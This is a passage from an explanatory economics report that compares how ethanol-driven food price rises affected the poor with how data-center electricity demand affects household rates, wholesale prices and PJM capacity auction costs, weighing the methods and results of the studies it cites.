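Wages account for most of the reversal. When Ivanic and Martin let wages rise but gave farmers no income from larger harvests, doubling food prices cut poverty by 5.7 percentage points instead of raising it by 13. Even in the long run, a 10% price rise reduces poverty in only 24 of the 31 countries and a doubling does so in only 16, and large increases still raise poverty in cities.

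These wage effects are modeled, not observed. In the model, a 10% rise in all food prices raises unskilled wages by 10% or more in many of the 31 countries, an elasticity of at least 1. Chakravorty and colleagues measured an elasticity of only 0.2 to 0.3 in rural India and cite an earlier short-run estimate of 0.22 for Bangladesh. A farm laborer who spends half of their income on food needs an elasticity of 0.5 to break even, so they gain under the model's figure but lose under the measured ones. The Indian estimate may be too low, because it compares districts within the same state and misses any wage increase that the whole state shares.

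Derek Headey, an economist at IFPRI, examined actual changes in poverty instead of simulating household incomes. In *Food Prices and Poverty Reduction in the Long Run*, Headey (2014) compared changes in countries' poverty rates with changes in their domestic food prices and found that higher prices were associated with less poverty over one to five years. In the published version, *Food Prices and Poverty*, Headey (2018) attributes this to how strongly farm output and wages responded.

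*Higher food prices are better for the poor in the long run*, an article from the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, reports an estimated fall in poverty of 0.35 to 0.64 points for each 1% rise in food prices. This effect is surprisingly large, since a 10% rise would cut poverty by 3.5 to 6.4 points, at least two and a half times Ivanic and Martin's long-run figure. Some of the fall may instead be due to rapid economic growth, which can reduce poverty while also raising food prices because people buy more food. Headey tried to isolate price changes with outside causes, but calls the resulting evidence only "indicative".

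In an article for the Food Security Portal, a food policy website, Headey also acknowledges that no one really knows how long wages take to catch up. The little research on the question came almost entirely from Bangladesh and was already dated.

Headey and Martin (2016), in *The impact of food prices on poverty and food security*, warn that survey errors may seriously distort estimates of how much food the poor buy. For example, a farmer who forgets part of last year's harvest can look like a net buyer of food. If such mistakes are common, the short-run studies overstate the harm from higher prices.

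The World Bank estimates that world poverty kept falling through the food crisis. This is consistent with the short-run studies, which estimate how many more people were poor than would have been without the price rise. But it makes it harder to argue that expensive food was a lasting disaster for the poor as a whole.

Ethanol's effect on poverty probably changed over time. The short-run estimates fit 2008 and 2011 better, because prices jumped before wages could follow. The long-run estimates are more relevant to a mandate that keeps crop prices somewhat higher for decades, and they suggest that many rural poor people eventually gained. City families and laborers whose wages lagged probably did not. A family that sold its animals or took a child out of school to buy food in 2008 may never have recovered the loss, even if wages later rose. Headey, too, supports temporary help for poor households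 when food prices are volatile.

### American farmers and shoppers

The distinction between buyers and sellers also applies within American farming, where corn growers sell the crop and livestock farmers buy it. O'Malley and Searle (2021), in *The impact of the U.S. Renewable Fuel Standard on food and feed prices*, estimated how much each gained or lost. They work for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that favors tighter rules on crop-based biofuels. They attribute 4.8 billion gallons of ethanol to the RFS and multiply that by the median price effect in 15 studies, which gives a 12% rise in the price of corn. Carter and colleagues estimated a 31% rise, so there is little sign that the council's policy views inflated its estimate.

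At that price, corn growers received an extra $5.9 billion in revenue in 2019, but they didn't keep all of it. Farmers rent about half of American cropland, and landlords can raise the rent when a lease comes up for renewal. Berry and colleagues found that farmland prices rose almost in proportion to crop prices. Much of the lasting gain therefore went to whoever owned the land when prices rose, while young farmers who bought or rented land later paid more.

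Livestock farmers lost about $2.8 billion, or 1.7% of their revenue. Feed costs rose by about 6% for pigs and poultry, 4% for beef cattle and 1% for dairy cows. O'Malley and Searle had no data on how much of the increase farmers passed on to shoppers, so they assumed half. They also assumed that without the RFS livestock would eat 57% less distillers grains, although they attribute only a third of ethanol to the law. The 57% figure therefore overstates how much cheap feed the law provided, so the true loss may be larger.

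O'Malley and Searle estimate that the RFS added just 0.1% to Americans' grocery spending, or about $5 a year for a household that spends $5,000. The estimate covers only meat, eggs and dairy products, where most of the effect of expensive corn should appear. Even if farmers passed on the entire cost, these foods would cost between 0.2% and 1.8% more.

The average American household spends 6.6% of its income on groceries, while the average Nigerian household spends 56% of its income on food. Crops also make up a smaller share of the price of food in America. For both reasons, higher crop prices hurt households in poor countries more, although tariffs and bad roads can keep some changes in world prices from reaching local markets. Condon and colleagues reviewed a few studies of food security and concluded that, on balance, more biofuel probably raises the number of people abroad who are poor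 or at risk of hunger. American corn growers and landowners received much of the gain, and many of the people who lost most had no vote on the policy.

### What carries over to electricity bills

None of these studies covers electricity, but the same budget-share calculation applies. If rates rise by 10%, a household that spends 6% of its income on electricity loses 0.6% of its income, and one that spends 2% loses 0.2%. These losses are much smaller than those from higher food prices in poor countries, but poorer households still lose a larger share.

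Higher electricity prices are likely to benefit fewer people than higher food prices. Hundreds of millions of poor people grow food or work for someone who does, whereas almost every household is a net buyer of electricity. Some households sell power from rooftop solar panels, but the poorest can seldom afford them. Power plants also employ few people relative to their revenue, so a higher wholesale price mostly benefits their owners. Building data centers and power plants creates jobs, and data centers can pay substantial local taxes, but the people who benefit may not be those whose bills rise.

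Higher food prices can eventually raise the incomes of poor farm workers, even if prices stay high. Households facing higher electricity rates have no similar source of income, so relief has to come from new supply that brings rates back down, data centers paying more of the shared costs, or direct help with bills.

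## Statistical studies of data centers and household electricity rates

A data center can push up the price of power while also sharing the cost of plants and wires, so in theory household rates nearby could rise or fall. Economists have tried to measure the net effect in the United States. One study finds that data centers lowered household rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Several others find that data centers raised rates, mostly by 1% or 2%.

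Both effects are small compared with everything else that affected electricity prices. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) reports that the average price rose by over 29% between 2019 and 2025. In California, wildfire costs alone add about 4 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour.

### States with growing demand

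The simplest approach is to compare states. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand for electricity grew. An update that added 2025 reached the same conclusion. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consulting firm's review of the research, cites North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska, where business demand grew substantially while household prices fell after adjusting for inflation. Data centers use over 20% of Virginia's electricity, yet Watten and colleagues note that household rates there rose about as much as the national average.

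This correlation is weak evidence that data centers lower rates, because firms that use a lot of power look for places where it is cheap. Expensive power can also drive customers away, and California's wildfire costs would have raised rates there with or without data centers. Wiser's team measured total demand, which includes factories and oil fields as well as data centers.

The one notable exception in the laboratory's comparison is PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states from Virginia to Illinois. Its capacity prices (payments to power plants for being available when demand peaks) rose sharply, partly because of data centers.

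### The 1947 highway plan

Roberts and Schlenker used the weather as an instrumental variable, and Watten and colleagues use the length of interstate highway that federal planners drew through each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow highways, and data centers need fiber. Highways also bring people and industry, which could affect rates in other ways, so Watten and colleagues control for each state's population and economic output.

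The calculation first uses highway length to predict how much data-center capacity each state added from 2015 to 2024. It then compares what households paid for electricity with that predicted capacity, holding their electricity use fixed. Both stages compare states within the same region.

In the main estimate, 1% more data-center capacity lowers household rates by 0.035%, so a doubling lowers them by about 2.4%. Capacity in the average household's state grew roughly fivefold from 2019 to 2024, which gives the 6%. (Watten and colleagues call this growth of 160%, but their measure is logarithmic, and a rise of 1.6 on that scale is close to a fivefold increase.)

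The first stage is weak by a common rule of thumb, which calls for an F statistic of at least 10. The F statistic measures how well the instrument (highways) predicts the supposed cause (data centers) relative to the noise in the data. With a single instrument, it is the estimated link divided by its standard error, squared. Here the estimated link is 1.30 and its standard error is 0.46, so F is just under 8.

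A weak instrument is a problem because the method in effect divides the highways' effect on rates by their effect on data centers. Given its standard error, the effect on data centers could plausibly be as low as 0.4 or as high as 2.2. If the effect on rates stayed the same, the final estimate would be −0.12 at the low value and −0.02 at the high value, instead of −0.035. Ordinary confidence intervals tend to understate this uncertainty. Dividing by a small number also turns any small direct link between highways and electricity rates into a large error.

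Watten and colleagues respond with the Anderson–Rubin test, which avoids the division. To test whether data centers have no effect, they check whether highway length predicts household rates once the controls are in place. If data centers had no effect and the instrument were valid, a relationship as strong as the one they find would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. Repeating the test for other possible effects gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.121 to −0.014, which excludes any increase in rates. When they use only the years 2019 to 2024, the F statistic rises to 21.6, but the estimated effect falls by half, to −0.017. At that rate the 6% would be nearer 3%, although the two estimates count capacity from different starting years.

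The Anderson–Rubin test remains reliable when an instrument is weak, but not when it is invalid. States with a lot of highway for their population are usually large and sparsely populated, which could affect electricity rates through longer power lines or better sites for wind farms. The estimate barely changes when Watten and colleagues control for new wind, solar and gas plants, which is somewhat reassuring. The study treats Texas and California as separate regions, each containing only one state, so the highway comparison can't use either of them.

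The highway plan also never changes, so the main estimate can't compare each state with itself over time. When Watten and colleagues instead compare year-to-year changes, they find an effect of zero. They suggest that savings take time to appear, but the same pattern would arise if states with more highways had lower rates for a lasting reason unrelated to data centers.

The 6% fall also looks too large for Watten and colleagues' explanation that data centers share fixed costs. Data centers used 4.5% of American electricity in 2024 and less than half as much five years earlier, so they added roughly 2.5% to demand. Watten and colleagues calculate that when the grid has spare capacity, serving new demand costs about half the average rate. At that cost, 2.5% more demand would lower the average rate by about 1.2%. Households pay roughly half of all electricity revenue, so even if they received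 the entire saving, their rates would fall by only about 2.5%. This calculation, which Watten and colleagues don't make, suggests that the true effect, if rates fell at all, is near the small end of their interval, about 2%.

### Utilities before and after data centers arrive

Other economists compared individual utilities, most of which serve only part of a state. Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, linked the arrival of data centers from 2010 to 2024 to utilities' prices and investments. They estimate that these arrivals raise average retail rates by 2.7% and residential rates by 2.1%. The increase averages 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, the private companies whose profits state regulators set as a return on the equipment they own.

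They attribute the rate increases to utilities building more and regulators allowing them to earn a return on more equipment. Rates rose less where the utility also used its equipment more fully, as the average-cost argument predicts.

These estimates may also be too large. In a county study covering the same years, discussed below, the median data center drew only 10 megawatts. Running nonstop, it would use 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.9% of sales at a utility that sells 10 TWh. To raise the average rate by 2.7%, supplying each unit of electricity to the data center would have to cost about four times the average. That seems unlikely for one small facility. An increase of that size is more plausible if several data centers followed the first, or if the utility added capacity in advance for them.

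*Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study by Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They matched 385 data centers to 42 utilities and estimated what prices would have been from 2020 to 2025 without the added data center capacity. By their estimate, data centers raised residential prices by $1.70 per MWh and industrial prices by $5.40 per MWh, about 4% and 15% of the total price increases over the period.

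A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more, or 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) gives the average residential price in July 2026 as 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the increase is a little under 1% of that price.

The Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers found no discernible increase in household rates from big technology companies' data centers. The increases were associated with colocation centers, which rent space to other firms. Perhaps the big companies negotiate contracts that cover more of the cost of serving them, or choose places with spare capacity. The effect on households was also smaller at utilities that had experience with large industrial customers and already used their equipment heavily. The finding about equipment use is surprising, because a utility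 with idle equipment should have more to gain from a new customer.

A third study, by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California, covers retail rates from 2015 to 2025. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a National Center for Energy Analytics brief that Hiatt co-wrote, reports that a doubling of a utility's data-center capacity is associated with a 0.62% increase in residential prices, or about $1 per MWh. Watten and colleagues report that US data-center capacity grew by a factor of 3.5 between 2019 and 2024. At a utility with that much growth, the increase would be about 1.1%, close to the Harvard and Pennsylvania result. Ryu and Hiatt call their result an association rather than a proven effect, because fast-growing areas may attract data centers and also have rising rates for other reasons.

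### Counties and ZIP codes

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also use instrumental variables but reach the opposite conclusion from Watten and colleagues, finding that data-center growth raises electricity prices. They find that it also raises employment, wages and house prices. They reason that when the data-center business booms abroad, counties that were already close to major fiber lines should attract more of the American growth. A second instrument replaces closeness to fiber with each county's share of college-educated city residents in 1980. Both instruments combine a local trait with changes over time, which the highway plan can't do. However, well-connected counties with many graduates may have grown for other reasons, and that growth could also affect electricity prices.

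Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech compared counties in the three years before and after a data center opened, between 2010 and 2024. They detected an effect on electricity prices in only a subset of counties. The median data center in their study was 10 megawatts, a hundredth the size of the 1-gigawatt campuses that AI firms now build, so the result is a poor guide to how those campuses affect prices.

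In New Jersey, which is part of PJM, Rutgers University researchers initially found higher household electricity bills in ZIP codes with data centers. When they compared those ZIP codes only with places that had similar bills beforehand, the difference fell to about $0.90 a month (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). It was about $1.84 after they accounted for household income. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they found no significant difference when they compared utilities.

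ZIP codes are a poor unit for studying whether data centers raise household electricity rates. Households in neighboring ZIP codes often have the same utility and pay the same rates, so comparing them can't detect a rate increase they share. The comparison mostly picks up differences in how much electricity they use.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main studies.

| Study | Years | What it compares | Result | Institution, funding and ties |
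|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | 2019–24, updated to 2025 | States, by growth in total demand | Smaller price increases where demand grew | US government laboratory |
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–24 | States, with the highway plan as an instrument | Residential rates down about 6% in 2019–24 | Two authors at the Electric Power Research Institute, one at the company Watershed |
| Meeks and colleagues | 2010–24 | Utilities, by arrival of data centers | Residential rates up 2.1%, average rates up 2.7% | Published by an MIT energy policy center |
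| Rana, Kaps and Netessine | 2020–25 | 42 utilities, against an estimated counterfactual | Residential prices up $1.70 per MWh, industrial up $5.40 | No funding from the companies discussed; Netessine was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026 |
| Ryu and Hiatt | 2015–25 | Utilities, by data-center capacity | Residential prices up 0.62% per doubling | University of Southern California, a partner of the think tank NCEA |
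| Yue and Zeng | 2010–24 | Counties, three years before and after | Effect in only a subset of counties | Georgia Tech |

The years covered do not by themselves explain why the studies' results differ. Latitude Media, an energy news site, points out that a study ending in 2024 misses most of the AI boom, when utilities began to run short of spare capacity. This is a good reason not to extend the result of Watten and colleagues to 2026. But the study by Meeks and colleagues also ends in 2024 and finds an increase, while the Harvard and Pennsylvania study includes 2025 and finds a smaller increase.

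The choice between studying states and studying utilities matters more. If a data center raises rates by 2.1% at a utility that serves a third of a state's households, the state average rises by only 0.7%, which is easy to miss among the effects of wildfires and storms on rates. Averaging can hide an increase but can't turn it into a 6% fall, which must have another cause, such as savings that take years to build up or a flaw in the highway comparison.

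Meeks and colleagues find larger increases in restructured markets, where independent companies own the power plants. Utilities there buy much of their power at the wholesale price, so their costs rise more when a data center raises that price.

The evidence on types of utility is harder to reconcile. Ryu and Hiatt find increases mainly at rural cooperatives and city-owned utilities, and no significant effect at investor-owned ones, which is the reverse of what Meeks and colleagues find. NCEA suggests that small utilities are less able to protect themselves against swings in the wholesale price, but investor-owned utilities earn more when they build more. Both arguments are plausible. The two studies also measure different things: one looks at the arrival of a first data center, the other at a doubling of capacity. A first data center may require a new substation or power line that later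 ones can share, so the study of doubling could miss much of that expense.

The costs may also not have reached bills yet. Rivera Rivota and colleagues explain that a regulated utility needs state officials to approve its costs before it can charge for them. It then recovers the price of new equipment over many years. Utilities' requests for rate increases reached a record $18.2 billion in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019, though much of that is for replacing old equipment and preparing for storms. In *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, Tuvel (2026) sums up the Rutgers team's answer to that question as "mostly not yet". The delay can also hide savings, since a new data center often takes time to reach full power use.

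Rates started to rise faster in 2025. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*, residential prices rose by 6% that year, or 2.6% after inflation. Lawrence Berkeley's researchers list fuel and wholesale power as a cause in 21 states and local distribution lines in 16. But data centers can raise wholesale prices, so they may have contributed to the increases attributed to wholesale power.

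All the comparisons between places miss any effect those places share. If data centers in Virginia raise the wholesale price across PJM, rates may rise just as much in a part of Pennsylvania with no data centers. Comparing the two would suggest that data centers had no effect. Watten and colleagues tried to measure the effect of data centers in neighboring states, but their instrument was far too weak for this, with an F statistic of 0.7. They also leave out any effect on the national price of natural gas, which they expect was small.

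The utility studies suggest that data centers raised household rates by about 1% or 2% in the places that host them, and the instrumental-variable study of counties also suggests an increase. The evidence that rates fell depends mostly on an instrument that can't use changes over time. But the published estimates of an increase are also preliminary, and a fall of about 1% is hard to rule out.

Funding doesn't neatly explain the disagreement. Two of the researchers who found a fall in rates work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which Latitude Media describes as utility-owned, and utilities gain from selling more power. But NCEA, which blames rising rates partly on wind and solar, still reports a small increase from data centers. Interested groups have been more active in summarizing the research. Google.org supported Rivera Rivota and colleagues' review. The Data Center Coalition,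 the industry's trade association, promoted E3's review in *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026). E3 published that review in May 2026, a month before Meeks and colleagues released the first version of their study.

### Which customers pay more

Three of the studies find that households do better than businesses, though they disagree about the overall effect. Watten and colleagues find that rates fall more for households. Meeks and colleagues find a smaller increase for households than for all customers together, and the Harvard and Pennsylvania study finds an industrial increase three times the residential one. These results make it less likely that utilities have routinely shifted data centers' costs onto households. The evidence isn't conclusive, because data centers are commercial or industrial customers. If a data center pays an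 unusually high rate, the average industrial price rises even if no factory pays more.

Lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost of powering AI data centers in 2025, according to a November 2026 study covered in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026).

This is partly because poorer households spend a larger share of their income on electricity. But the amounts are small. Even for a household that spends 6% of its income on electricity, a 2.1% rate increase costs about 0.13% of income.

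The rural part of the finding fits Ryu and Hiatt's result better than Meeks and colleagues', because cooperatives serve much of rural America. A cooperative has few customers to share the cost of a new line or an expensive power purchase, and a large data center could come to dominate its sales. If investor-owned utilities have the larger increases instead, more of the burden should fall on cities and suburbs. But an extra $1.70 a month is minor for most families, and far less than what high food prices cost poor households in 2008.

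### Corn prices and the predictions of theory

The 2008 estimates of biofuels' effect ranged from 3% to 75% largely because they were shares of different things. Reports on data centers have also mixed different measures. Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article that mentions the Harvard and Pennsylvania figure of 4% and then the figure of 2.1% from Meeks and colleagues. The 4% is a share of the price increase, while the 2.1% is a change in the price itself. As a change in price, the 4% is a rise of about 1%, which is less than half the figure from Meeks and colleagues.

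Putting the corn estimates on a common scale removed much of the disagreement, and nearly all the studies agreed that ethanol raised prices. The electricity estimates still differ in direction on a common scale. Watten and colleagues estimate that household rates fall 2.4% with each doubling of data center capacity, while Ryu and Hiatt estimate that they rise 0.62%, a gap of only 3 percentage points.

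Economists also had a better instrument for corn, because harvests fail because of the weather, whatever the price of grain. Companies consider the price of power when they choose where to put data centers, which makes it harder to isolate the data centers' effect on that price. However, researchers studying electricity can compare the country's many separate utilities, whereas Carter and colleagues had to estimate a counterfactual from past behavior because corn has one world market.

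The theoretical prediction for a market with fixed supply clearly fails for the country as a whole. According to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, data centers' share of American electricity rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023. If supply couldn't grow and a 10% price rise cut other customers' use by only 1%, that increase would have raised prices by about 25%. But residential rates roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024. The grid had spare capacity, and companies built more.

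The average-cost calculation fits these findings much better because it allows for a small rise or fall in rates. In the earlier example of a hypothetical utility that buys all its power at the market price, a 10% wholesale increase turned a 3% saving into a rise of about 1%. The Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers found an increase of roughly that size, and the example is also consistent with Meeks and colleagues' finding of larger increases in restructured markets.

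## Electricity market models and capacity auctions

Besides studying what households have paid for electricity, economists can simulate a power market with and without data centers, much as they simulated farming with and without ethanol. In these simulations, data centers have raised wholesale prices by a few percent so far, and would raise them much more if companies build the data centers they have announced. In the eastern United States, customers have also begun paying for the expected demand of data centers that no one has built yet.

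### How a dispatch model sets a price

A dispatch model simulates how a grid operator chooses which power plants to run each hour. It starts with demand and subtracts the output of wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear plants, which cost little to run. It then adds the remaining plants, cheapest first, until supply meets demand. The running cost of the last plant added sets the price that every plant receives.

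Suppose a region needs 10 gigawatts (GW) from coal and gas plants on a hot afternoon, including 1.5 GW for a data center. It has 6 GW of coal plants that cost $31 per megawatt-hour to run, 3 GW of efficient gas plants at $40 and 2 GW of old gas plants at $70. The region needs some of the old plants, so the price is $70. Without the data center it would need only 8.5 GW, the old plants would stay off, and the price would be $40. The data center therefore costs the other customers an extra $255,000 in that hour. On a mild day, when the region needs 8 GW in total, the price is $40 with or without the data center.

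*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, makes this calculation for every hour from January 2021 to September 2025 in 22 American regions. It derives running costs from government records of fuel use and output. In 2025 the average coal unit cost $31 per MWh to run, the average gas unit $47 and the average oil unit $356, so the price can climb quickly once the cheaper units are all in use.

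Data centers' actual power use is harder to establish. About a third of the data centers in the dataset don't publish their capacity, and none publish how much of it they use. Kay and colleagues therefore tried several assumptions about power use, ranging from constant full power at every data center to less than half of that.

Data centers raised wholesale prices by an estimated 2% to 6% on average nationwide, the range used earlier for the hypothetical utility. The effect was largest in Virginia and the Carolinas, at about $5 per MWh, or more than 10%, and about $4 in the Northwest. In Texas, which had the second most data centers, it was less than $1, probably because companies there built new power plants faster than anywhere else in the country.

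Cheap power doesn't seem to determine where companies build data centers. Virginia and the Carolinas had 39% of the country's data-center computing in 2024–25. Kay and colleagues calculate that if data centers had been placed only to minimize the running cost of power plants, the region would have had less than 1% and Texas about half. This is a reason to doubt that AI firms will move to other grids when power becomes expensive.

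In the model, the plants that supplied the extra power in New England and California were almost all gas plants, while coal plants supplied a good deal of it in the upper Midwest. By 2025 the additional emissions came to between 5 and 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a month.

Under one of the middle assumptions, plants that burn fuel earned $34.4 billion more over the period than they would have without data centers. Of this, $21.8 billion covered running costs and the other $12.6 billion was a gain for the plants' owners. Only $5.6 billion of that gain was in regions with competitive wholesale markets. Elsewhere, regulated utilities charge customers what their plants cost to run, so the gain should eventually go back to customers. But these figures leave out nuclear, wind and solar plants, many of which also receive the higher market price.

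Kay and colleagues keep the same power plants in both versions of the model. Without data centers, companies might have closed more old plants or built fewer new ones. Prices would then have been higher than the model's estimate without them, and the true effect of data centers would be smaller. They also hold the flow of power between regions fixed, so a region that imports power has to serve its data centers entirely from its own plants. That probably makes the estimate for Virginia too high and the estimates for its neighbors too low.

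### Projections to 2028

The same model projects much larger effects by 2028. If companies build every data center they have announced and run it at full power all the time, wholesale prices rise by about 50%, and in many hours there aren't enough power plants to meet demand. Kay and colleagues consider this highly unlikely. Their middle assumptions cut planned data center capacity by 40%, because some projects will fail and others will generate their own power. Prices then rise by about 20%.

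By one estimate, energy makes up about half of the retail price of electricity, so a 20% increase in wholesale prices would raise retail rates by about 10%, or 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour at the average residential price of July 2026. This would add roughly 0.12 percentage points to inflation in 2028.

The projection takes planned power plants as given and assumes that no one responds to the higher price. Kay and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because new plants wait more than five years for a grid connection. But owners need much less time to postpone closing an old plant, so prices may rise somewhat less than projected for a given number of data centers. They would rise more than projected if developers canceled planned wind and solar farms.

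### Texas if every announced project opens

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 data-center projects in Texas with a combined capacity of 38.9 GW by 2030. It assumes that companies complete all the projects, run them at about 90% of capacity and take all their power from the grid. At every hour, the projects would add 33 to 38 GW to demand, which now ranges from 35 to 85 GW.

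Unlike the Dallas model, this one adds the cheapest combination of power plants, batteries and transmission lines that meets demand. In the main case, which uses the weather of May to October 2023, the average wholesale price rises from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh. This adds 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour to what households pay. Strengthening the transmission network costs $32 billion, and a typical household's share adds another 0.52 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total increase is 1.64 cents, 68% of it from the wholesale price. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16.40 more, almost ten times the increase that the Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers found for 2020 to 2025.

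The increase falls to 0.92 cents if companies can build gas plants beside the data centers. The model then places 26.9 GW of new gas plants at 44 of the 51 sites. That looks optimistic for 2030, because Newkirk and colleagues report waits of four to seven years for gas turbines.

Many of the 371 projects may never open, but that would reduce the wholesale part of the increase less than proportionally. If companies build only a quarter of the capacity, the wholesale part is still 0.67 cents, or 60% of the full amount, and if they build three-quarters, it is 0.76 cents. Once Texas runs out of spare plants, the price must rise enough to pay for new ones, and after that each additional gigawatt costs about the same to supply. The price that covers new plants is the long-run price in Crampes and Estache's model, except that existing users in Texas started out paying less than the cost of a new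 plant.

It also suggests that the model's estimate of data centers' effect on prices is too high. The comparison case uses electricity demand from 2019 to 2023, when Texas needed few new plants. By 2030, growth in other demand may have used up the spare capacity, in which case some of the price increase would have happened without data centers. About 8 GW of the 38.9 GW was already operating, so the older demand figures may include part of it. Without those 8 GW, the wholesale part falls to 0.77 cents.

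Other choices could make the estimate too low. The main case leaves out most of the very high prices that occur in a few hours of shortage. When Zhou and colleagues represent how Texas prices scarce reserves, the wholesale part is 0.81 cents in 2023 weather but 2.34 to 2.89 cents in the weather of the other four years. Adding the transmission charge gives a total of roughly 1.3 to 3.5 cents, and 1.64 cents is near the lower end.

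### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM, whose grid serves about 67 million people, holds auctions to decide which power plants it pays to be available when demand peaks. PJM forecasts the peak for a year that starts in June and adds a reserve, currently 20%. It accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price. PJM normally holds the auction about three years ahead, but it held the last two less than two years ahead.

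The table lists prices starting with the auction for 2024/25. Prices, costs and simulated prices come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column gives estimates by Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. RTO Insider reported the estimate for 2025/26, and Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reported the one for the latest auction. The 2026/27 figure is the monitor's four-auction total of $29.4 billion minus the other three estimates.

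| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Simulated price without the temporary cap | Total cost (billions) | Part due to data centers (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No temporary cap | $2.2 | Not given |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | No temporary cap | $14.7 | $9.3 (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | $16.1 | $7.3 (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | $16.4 | $6.5 (40%) |
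| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | $16.4 | $6.3 (38%) |

The price rose more than ninefold in one year, but from an unusually low starting point. The latest price is about twice the 2018/19 price of $164.77.

The monitor estimated data centers' share of the cost by calculating what each auction would have cost without them. The latest estimate, $6.3 billion, is about $94 a year for each person in the region. Businesses and the data centers themselves pay part of it, and some utilities avoid the auction price because they own plants or have long-term contracts.

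Since 2026/27 the cap has held down the actual price, and the monitor counts only the gap between that price and the price without data centers. The shrinking percentage therefore doesn't mean that data centers have become less important. Without the cap, the latest auction would have cost another $13.3 billion.

Capacity costs also rose because PJM changed how it rates power plants' reliability before the auction for 2025/26, which reduced the capacity they could sell. The monitor estimated that this change added about $4.4 billion, according to Utility Dive. Added to the $9.3 billion for data centers, that makes $13.7 billion, more than the total increase of $12.5 billion from the year before. The estimates overlap because the price jumped when demand grew and rated supply shrank together, and reversing either change would have prevented much of the jump. Economists had the same difficulty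 dividing the 2008 rise in food prices among its causes.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air* in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, put most of the blame on PJM, arguing that errors in its model of how much capacity the region needs cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Even if they are right, data centers could account for billions of dollars in costs, because a shortage makes both the errors and the new demand more expensive.

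### Paying for data centers that may never open

PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects, so a planned data center can raise the price before anyone builds it. The higher price applies to all the capacity PJM buys, not just the part for the data center. In the latest auction PJM bought 138,318 megawatts, so an increase of $10 per megawatt per day would cost about $505 million a year. If the data center never opens, customers don't get that money back.

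Expected demand from data centers not yet built accounted for $6.2 billion of the monitor's $6.5 billion estimate for the 2027/28 auction, Utility Dive reports. Over the three auctions from 2025/26, demand beyond that of existing data centers accounted for $21.3 billion, or 45% of the total cost.

Some of this demand won't appear. RTO Insider reports that utilities may never supply power to most projects with pending connection requests, and developers have canceled some large projects amid local opposition. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, warned that heavy losses in the data-center industry could leave other customers paying for plants and lines built to serve it.

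But an unbuilt data center isn't necessarily speculative. Building one takes about 18 months, and the last two auctions took place about 18 and 23 months before the years they covered. If PJM ignored every unbuilt data center, it could run short of power when some of them opened.

Expected ethanol demand raised corn prices in a similar way. Carter and colleagues found that traders began storing corn in 2006 for distilleries still under construction. But if investors had abandoned those distilleries, the traders would have sold the corn at a loss, lowering later prices. When PJM overestimates demand, its customers bear the loss instead. They get a larger reserve for a year, which makes blackouts less likely, but they can't carry it over to the next.

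The next auction, for 2029/30, is due to run from December 9 to 15, 2026, with a price cap of $337.83 (Liu, 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*). Consumer advocates from five states have asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power markets, to postpone it because the demand forecast includes data centers that may never open. PJM's market monitor also wants a delay (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). Removing a few doubtful projects from the forecast might reduce the shortage but leave the price at the cap, because the simulated price without a cap is far higher.

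### A tight power market and a tight grain market

Spare power plants steady electricity prices in roughly the way that stored grain steadies food prices. When reserves are ample, extra demand has little effect on the price. In the auction for 2024/25, PJM secured a reserve 2.7 percentage points above its target. For 2025/26 the excess fell to 0.7 points, and the price rose more than ninefold, partly because of the new reliability ratings. In the last two auctions, PJM fell short of its target by more than 5 points.

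At that stage a higher price brings in almost no more supply. In PJM's simulation of the latest auction, removing the cap raises the price by 71% but adds only 77 megawatts of capacity, or 0.06%. The implied supply elasticity is less than 0.001, compared with about 0.1 for staple crops. The simulation reuses the offers that owners made knowing there was a cap, so the true response might be somewhat larger. Still, nearly all of the extra $13.3 billion would have gone to plants that were going to be available anyway.

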